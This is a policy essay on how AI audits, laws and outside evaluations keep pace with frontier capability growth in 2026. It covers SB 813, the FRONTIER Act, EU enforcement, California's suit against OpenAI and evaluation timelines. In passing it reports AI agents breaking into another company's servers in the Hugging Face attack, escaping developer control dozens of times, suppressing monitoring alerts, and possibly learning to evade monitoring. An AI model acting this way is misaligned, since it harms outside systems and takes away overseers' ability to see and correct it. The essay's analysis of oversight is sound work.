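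SB 813 could still matter in court, because it makes an audit that followed the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company could show a jury a good audit in its defense. But if the company ignored a verifier's warnings and then caused the harm the verifier had warned about, the same rule could help the plaintiff.

### China's filing and the White House accord

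Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a sample that it ought to refuse.

This gives the Chinese regulator a routine power to hold up a launch, which no American state has. But the tests mostly cover what a model says, including politically forbidden content, with much less attention to whether it could help with a weapon or escape its developer's control. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese model that has passed this process may therefore never have undergone the kinds of tests that led to restrictions on GPT-6 Astra.

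The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the relevant risks but has no legal force. A company that hires a weak auditor to meet the accord's December deadline, or hires a good one and ignores it, faces no fine. Federal testing before release is also voluntary, Roll Call (2026) reported, both under the agreements with CAISI and under an executive order on reviews of frontier models that President Trump signed shortly before June's draft AI bill.

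A voluntary accord can take effect in weeks, whereas SB 813's criteria may take until 2028. It can also create a record of a company's claims. If a company falsely announces that it has met the accord's terms, a consumer protection agency might treat the announcement as deceptive.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they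 follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which can see unredacted records at any time.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, and the verifier judges whether those promises are good enough. Together they would remove the incentive SB 53 creates for weak frameworks, at least for the very largest companies. The verifier requirement would not cover a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue, however capable its models.

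The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the verifier to check for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $200 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse to run that risk, especially since much of the damage would fall on people other than the developer, who would collect much of the benefit. Verifiers would also have to estimate the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable method for either.

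A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal requires a fresh finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The power over internal use is an advance, since most frameworks and laws concentrate on release.

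The bill is less convincing on serious weaknesses that fall short of an emergency, which verifiers will find more often. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom (2026)).

The bill would also let officials raise its computing and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

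The bill is stricter than SB 53 about incidents. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified.

### Where the bill stands

The July bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reports. This clause targets laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

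Trahan has been rewriting it. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would leave state laws stricter than the federal one in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

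Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

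The White House may be the main obstacle. In February it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration says it wants one light national standard, so it might object less to a federal law than to Utah's bill. But a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place wouldn't provide a single standard.

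### What Brussels has done so far

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them within weeks to ask leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates these requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The office sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

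On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission has not publicly announced any such step against OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but these didn't give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic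 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen described the use of external testers as an obligation under the AI Act, but Article 55 is worded less firmly, and a company that hasn't signed the Code might contest that reading. Legal experts disagreed on the larger question of whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents at all, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test and mainly involved an internal research model. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers are operating outside the laboratory.

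If OpenAI or Anthropic won that argument, the EU's strongest powers would apply only once a model reaches the market, and would not cover much of the period that now worries evaluators most. The Commission could avoid the question by asking about released models, as it did in its August requests.

### California against OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission has been investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company's published safety claims could become evidence in a case.

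California was the first to go to court, on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given a flawed testing environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

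The suit relies on two general laws, not on new powers over AI. One bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, something that harms a whole community or many people. California argues under the second law that the danger to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This is a novel use of an old law, and a judge may hesitate to apply it to software testing as they would to a polluted river.

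Bonta's office also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still suggests how much an official can learn with legal powers, which the outside investigators of the July attack did not have.

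California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for either. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The other remedies are more serious. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could impose outside monitoring, which California's AI laws do not yet require.

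OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesman said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour, citing its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

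The reply has some merit, because Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all had tests that reached real systems in 2026. But a problem shared by the whole industry can still result from negligence.

The suit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers for a company that finds a similar flaw might tell it to write less down. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting prompt incident reports from use in lawsuits while still allowing claims based on the underlying conduct, roughly as US law does for air accident findings.

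### Ratings and public pressure

Publicity can have an effect even without a law. The best-known rating of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives them letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+.

The clearest effect of the index is that it gets companies to disclose information. In its answers to the institute's survey, for example, OpenAI said which checkpoints of o3 it had shared with outside testers. It is much harder to tell whether a poor grade makes a company safer, because companies face pressure from regulators, staff and customers at the same time. A grade based largely on public information may also reward good paperwork. A company could raise its grade by publishing a policy it had followed for years, and monitoring failures that nobody had discovered would not lower the grade.

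Voters may have more influence. In an exit poll after the November elections, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use doesn't necessarily want stricter tests of whether AI models could help make biological weapons.

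A rating would matter more if large customers or insurers used it. For example, a bank could refuse to buy from a company below a certain grade, which would cost the company money without a new law. For now, a bank would need more than a letter grade to defend that decision, because the index can't verify most of what happens inside the companies.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits object to companies assessing their own work. They also point to incidents that outsiders, including the Commission, learned about late or by accident. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably wouldn't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in". At a California hearing on AB 1405, a supporter drew a comparison with accounting, saying that business could not work without audited financial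 statements, according to a summary by Citizen Portal.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside assessment, the first federal mandate of this kind it had backed, but had not endorsed the whole bill. OpenAI's support makes it harder to claim that audits would ruin a leading developer. But the company risks little by supporting a bill with no clear path through Congress, and the details it hasn't endorsed may be the important ones.

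Opponents worry about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws of every kind, it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

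That cost looks modest. A company that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, and $1 million would be about 0.03% of that spending. For a company at the bottom of the middle tier, which spends about $333 million a year, a $600,000 audit would be less than 0.2% of spending. Delay could cost far more, especially if a launch had to wait for the auditor, and so could differing state rules. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argued in a December debate that such differences weigh most on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but the FRONTIER Act's audit rules don't apply to small businesses.

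The objection about immature standards is harder to answer. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register of auditors without such standards would "breed distrust". Evaluators have said similar things. If the law requires a verdict that nobody knows how to reach, auditors will still issue one, and companies will advertise it.

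Without any new science, an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, waited as long as it said it would, reported its incidents and gave evaluators the model it claimed to have given them. A sensible law would require these audits now and leave overall verdicts on risk until the methods improve. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is close to this, but its verifiers would also have to try to judge overall risk.

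Compulsory audits would also give more people access to developers' secrets. Controlled interfaces and supervised reading rooms can limit the danger, but a small audit firm that works for several developers would be an attractive target for spies. A law should therefore set security standards for auditors too. SB 813 at least lets the state consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a verifier.

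Opponents argue that audits would make American companies less competitive by slowing them while foreign rivals carried on. The strength of this argument depends on how long the audits take. A yearly review of records need not delay any particular model, but a compulsory test before every release could. Developers that sell in Europe are already subject to the AI Act wherever they are based. An American audit that the European Commission also accepted would therefore add less work than opponents suggest, though no such arrangement exists yet.

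### Licensed private verifiers

Some people who doubt that either companies or governments can regulate AI well propose private regulators licensed by the government. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for such "regulatory markets", partly in work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required outcome, such as a limit on the risk of a catastrophe. Companies would have to hire one of the licensed regulators, which would work out how to achieve that outcome. Because the regulators would compete, they would have more reason than a government department to find better and cheaper methods.

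Fathom makes the same case for AI models because the technology moves too fast for detailed rules written into law. The argument is persuasive, at least for testing methods. METR's time horizon suite needed major revision within a year, so a statute naming it would already have been out of date.

Companies may shop around for a lenient verifier. SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result, but a verifier that gives a client a failing result can still lose next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act bars the yearly auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The developer would still hire its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories once hired their own auditors.

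The bill addresses this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is better than Gujarat's old rule, but the threat may be remote. If a lenient verifier had a 2% chance each year of a failure serious enough to expose it, it would still have about an 82% chance of keeping its licence for ten years (0.98 to the power of 10), and might win a lot of business in the meantime.

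The exception could also distort the reports. A verifier could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, with a recommended fix for each, and the developer would struggle to tell which were urgent. If only three or four organisations were qualified, the government might hesitate to close one because its clients would have no other verifier to use.

The licensing office should find out which verifiers are lenient before a disaster happens. It could occasionally have two verifiers assess the same developer without seeing each other's work, or give all verifiers a model with a planted flaw and publish the names of those that missed it.

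## Measuring whether oversight keeps up with capability growth

Planted flaws would show a licensing office which verifiers are lenient, but not that a strict verifier had taken six months to judge a model its developer replaced after three. To find out whether oversight keeps pace, someone has to measure its speed and compare it with the growth of capabilities. Useful measures include whether tests can still tell the best models apart, how long a new test stays useful, how many days outsiders get to test a model before release, and what share of frontier models they test. Other measures are how evaluators' staff and money compare with developers', how long incidents stay undisclosed, and how long a law takes to create a duty. Reliable figures exist for only some of these.

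### How fast capabilities are growing

METR has published several doubling times for its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its original estimate was about seven months, for models released since 2019. With the larger task suite it introduced in January 2026, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The estimated growth rate more than doubles depending on where the trend line starts.

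The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. On the old suite, it was 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

UK AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. That range doesn't cover the uncertainty in the tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and for much of the suite AISI relies on experts' guesses about how long a task takes.

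AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizon doubled every 4.2 months. AISI and METR used different tasks but found nearly the same doubling time, and that agreement is better evidence than either organisation's range. Four months is a reasonable working estimate for software and hacking, with seven months as the slow case. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

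A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes and that of o1, released 21 months later, at 40, so most of that increase fell within the range where progress is easier. The growth since then is harder to explain this way.

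Some of the fastest growth in AI capabilities may be happening out of public view. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was also about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

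Outsiders can't properly check the reported speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Three unreleased models also contribute to the trend, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support a less dramatic reading. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, since spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

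If the speed-up is real, AI capabilities now advance about as much during a three-month delay in oversight as they did during a six-month delay a year earlier.

### Abilities that have grown more slowly

Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures sped up in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update.

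AI looks less capable in data from real work than on benchmarks. The *Charts* essay estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The essay also finds that the task length for OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

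That is good evidence that reliability has lagged, but OpenAI's figures show faster progress at a lower success rate. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17.

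This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in which tasks researchers give agents, a caution from OpenAI that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats. Still, the calculation suggests that the optimists and the sceptics are partly describing different success rates. A company replacing an employee needs the higher rate, but an attacker who can retry may need only the lower one, so slow growth in reliability offers only limited reassurance about safety.

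### How long a test lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected and shortened the set in June 2026, but no plausible correction explains a change of that size.

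Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, rose even faster. The best score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that on 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. Less than six months after its release, the test could still measure some further improvement with the standard software, but almost none with OpenAI's tools.

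Neither is a safety test. METR's suite is closer to one, but it did not stay reliable for long either. METR released the enlarged version on 29 January 2026 and warned 14 weeks later, on 8 May, that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. It added longer tasks on 20 November, after another 28 weeks. OpenAI released Astra during that gap, so the best-known public measure of autonomy had no reliable reading for the models that mattered most. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", so the new tasks have not ended the problem.

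Forecasting errors make it harder to build tests in time. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. An evaluator who had used that forecast to design a year's worth of tasks would have made them too easy.

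AISI's narrow hacking suite is also nearly saturated. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI keep measuring the trend, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

AISI still had its cyber ranges, which simulate whole company networks. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The same model had done worse in earlier tests, so counting tests per release can miss important progress between checkpoints. AISI is now adding harder ranges and active defenders.

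A saturated test can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, though it can still show that one is. Evaluators could warn readers that a test is nearing saturation by publishing, with each result, the share of their hardest tasks that the best model still fails. If that share is close to zero, a decision to release a model shouldn't rely on the test.

### Days, staff and money

Outside evaluators often get much less than the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The first five entries below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and the last three come from accounts of Astra and Opus 5.5 by evaluators and the press.

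| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first checkpoint to release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Seven days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |
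| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Four working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, partly because the evaluators were testing for different things. The fairest comparison is SecureBio's testing time for OpenAI, which fell from six weekdays for GPT-5.5 to four for the much stronger Astra. METR's time with Anthropic's models rose from about one week to two. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest to the recommended 20 working days, but METR had to deliver preliminary results after 17.

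More days of testing would not answer every question. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

There is no reliable figure for the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, because nobody outside the companies knows how many models exist. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Neither number shows how many models the evaluators missed. METR warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models.

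METR's list of its work includes nine reports on models published in 2025, three of them on Chinese models and done without the developers' involvement. From January to September 2026 it published only two, but it completed five assessments or reviews of companies' safety work and incidents, up from two in all of 2025. This may be a better use of its staff, but it shows that in a small organisation, one measure of oversight can rise at the expense of another.

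The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, over three times that figure.

The gap in computing budgets may be wider. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, CAISI's entire annual allocation of $10 million would cover agents for about 17 researchers, at $600,000 each over 250 working days. The computing costs OpenAI less than customers pay, but an evaluator without free credits would have to pay the customer price. A full comparison would also need each developer's safety budget, which companies rarely publish.

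### From incident to disclosure, and from law to duty

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended, and Hugging Face had told the public five days earlier. OpenAI's disclosure came 24 days after the June alert about the agents' message board and about eight weeks after the first sign of such a board in May. A company can shorten the first of these delays by publishing faster, but it can shorten the other two only by recognising what its monitors have found.

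In the Australian Medicare case, the government waited at least two months. Two cases are too few for a meaningful average, which would require a complete list of incidents, and even the European Commission lacks one.

Laws are slower. Illinois's audit law, signed in July 2026, does not require audits until 2028, about 18 months later. California's SB 813 gives the state about 15 months from signing to write criteria for verifiers.

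If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the growth during a delay is 2^(d/T), where d is the delay and T is the doubling time. For Illinois's 18 months:

- With a doubling time of four months, there are 4.5 doublings, so the horizon grows about 23-fold.
- With a doubling time of seven months, there are about 2.6 doublings, so it grows about 6-fold.

If a model can handle a task of one working week when the law is signed, its successors would handle tasks of six weeks or about five months when the first audit year begins, depending on the assumed trend. The 89-day doubling time would give about a 70-fold increase. An auditor would also need time to finish the first report, so the effective delay may be longer.

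This compares the timing of a law with that of a trend, and doesn't mean that AI will be 23 times as dangerous in 2028. The horizon covers well-defined software tasks, whereas risk also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has, and how well its targets defend themselves. Defenders will have better models too. Fithian's result is another reason for caution, since equal multiples of the horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty. The trend could also speed up or slow down.

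Oversight will change before 2028, because the duties in California and New York and the promises in the White House accord all start earlier. Checks on whether a company kept its promises will stay useful longer than tests named in a statute. Legislators can reduce the damage from delay by writing the duty into law and letting a technical body update the tests.

Evaluators' own delays are small by comparison. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 43% in the nine weeks that METR took to publish its Frontier Risk Report.

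### Outside tests that changed a release

Short tests and slow laws would matter less if outsiders regularly found serious problems and companies acted on them. There are good examples of both, but few in which an outside test changed whether or how a company released a model.

| Case | Who found the problem | Who decided what to do | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, using its own evaluations and expert trials | OpenAI | Who could use the model's advanced cyber abilities |
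| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | The rollout, which it halted |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI | The security of a product already on sale |
| Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents, 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Oversight inside the company |
| OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents, 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Oversight inside the company |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | METR | Anthropic | The published safety argument for a model already in use |

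In the two cases where a release changed, the company's own tests came first and the company made the decision. These cases are still evidence that testing can work. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a restricted release in 27 days, far faster than any of these laws could have brought one about. But nobody outside OpenAI could have required the restriction, and OpenAI would be free to make the opposite choice next time.

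CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the clearest case of outsiders finding a serious flaw that the developer had missed. But CAISI attacked the version already on sale, too late to prevent customers from being exposed to the flaw. Outsiders may have prompted repairs before other releases without the public learning of them, because confidentiality terms often cover unreleased models. The public record may therefore understate what outside testing has achieved, but the public has little reason to be confident in testing it can't see.

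Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Few paid consultants would say this so plainly, which shows the value of an independent opinion. But the review came out in May, about three months after the model, so it could affect only the argument for a decision Anthropic had already made.

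Automation has made testing faster, including for outsiders, who can use open tools such as Petri. AISI had already shared its Inspect testing toolkit, and in June 2026 it opened more of its research software to other evaluators. But running the tests is often no longer the slow part. METR says the runs for a time horizon estimate should take about a day, but repairs and human review stretch the whole process to at least one to two weeks. People also still have to invent tests to replace saturated ones, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

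Developers are automating their work too. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Speeding up testing therefore helps oversight catch up only if development speeds up less.

Funding for evaluators has grown quickly. In six months of 2026, METR secured commitments worth about five times its donations for all of 2024, although the commitments may cover several years. METR's funding may therefore have kept up with the seven-month trend. No AI company could have prevented that growth, because METR's support comes mainly from private philanthropies. The much larger sum behind Accenture's evaluation work depends on Anthropic and Accenture, and OpenAI's four pilots exist because OpenAI agreed to them. As Mother Jones points out, companies still decide whether to grant access, so an evaluator with more money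 may still have nothing to test.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the strongest recent example of an outside check that was soon followed by a major decision. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, and it invited METR to examine that claim. Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted METR's report as showing that the models had probably crossed the threshold. Two more internal models finished training between August and October, around the time of the inquiry. Anthropic postponed training its next model on 30 November, 25 days after METR published its report, but it is unclear whether METR's findings influenced the decision. Developers could settle such questions by naming the outside findings that influenced each decision to delay or restrict a model.
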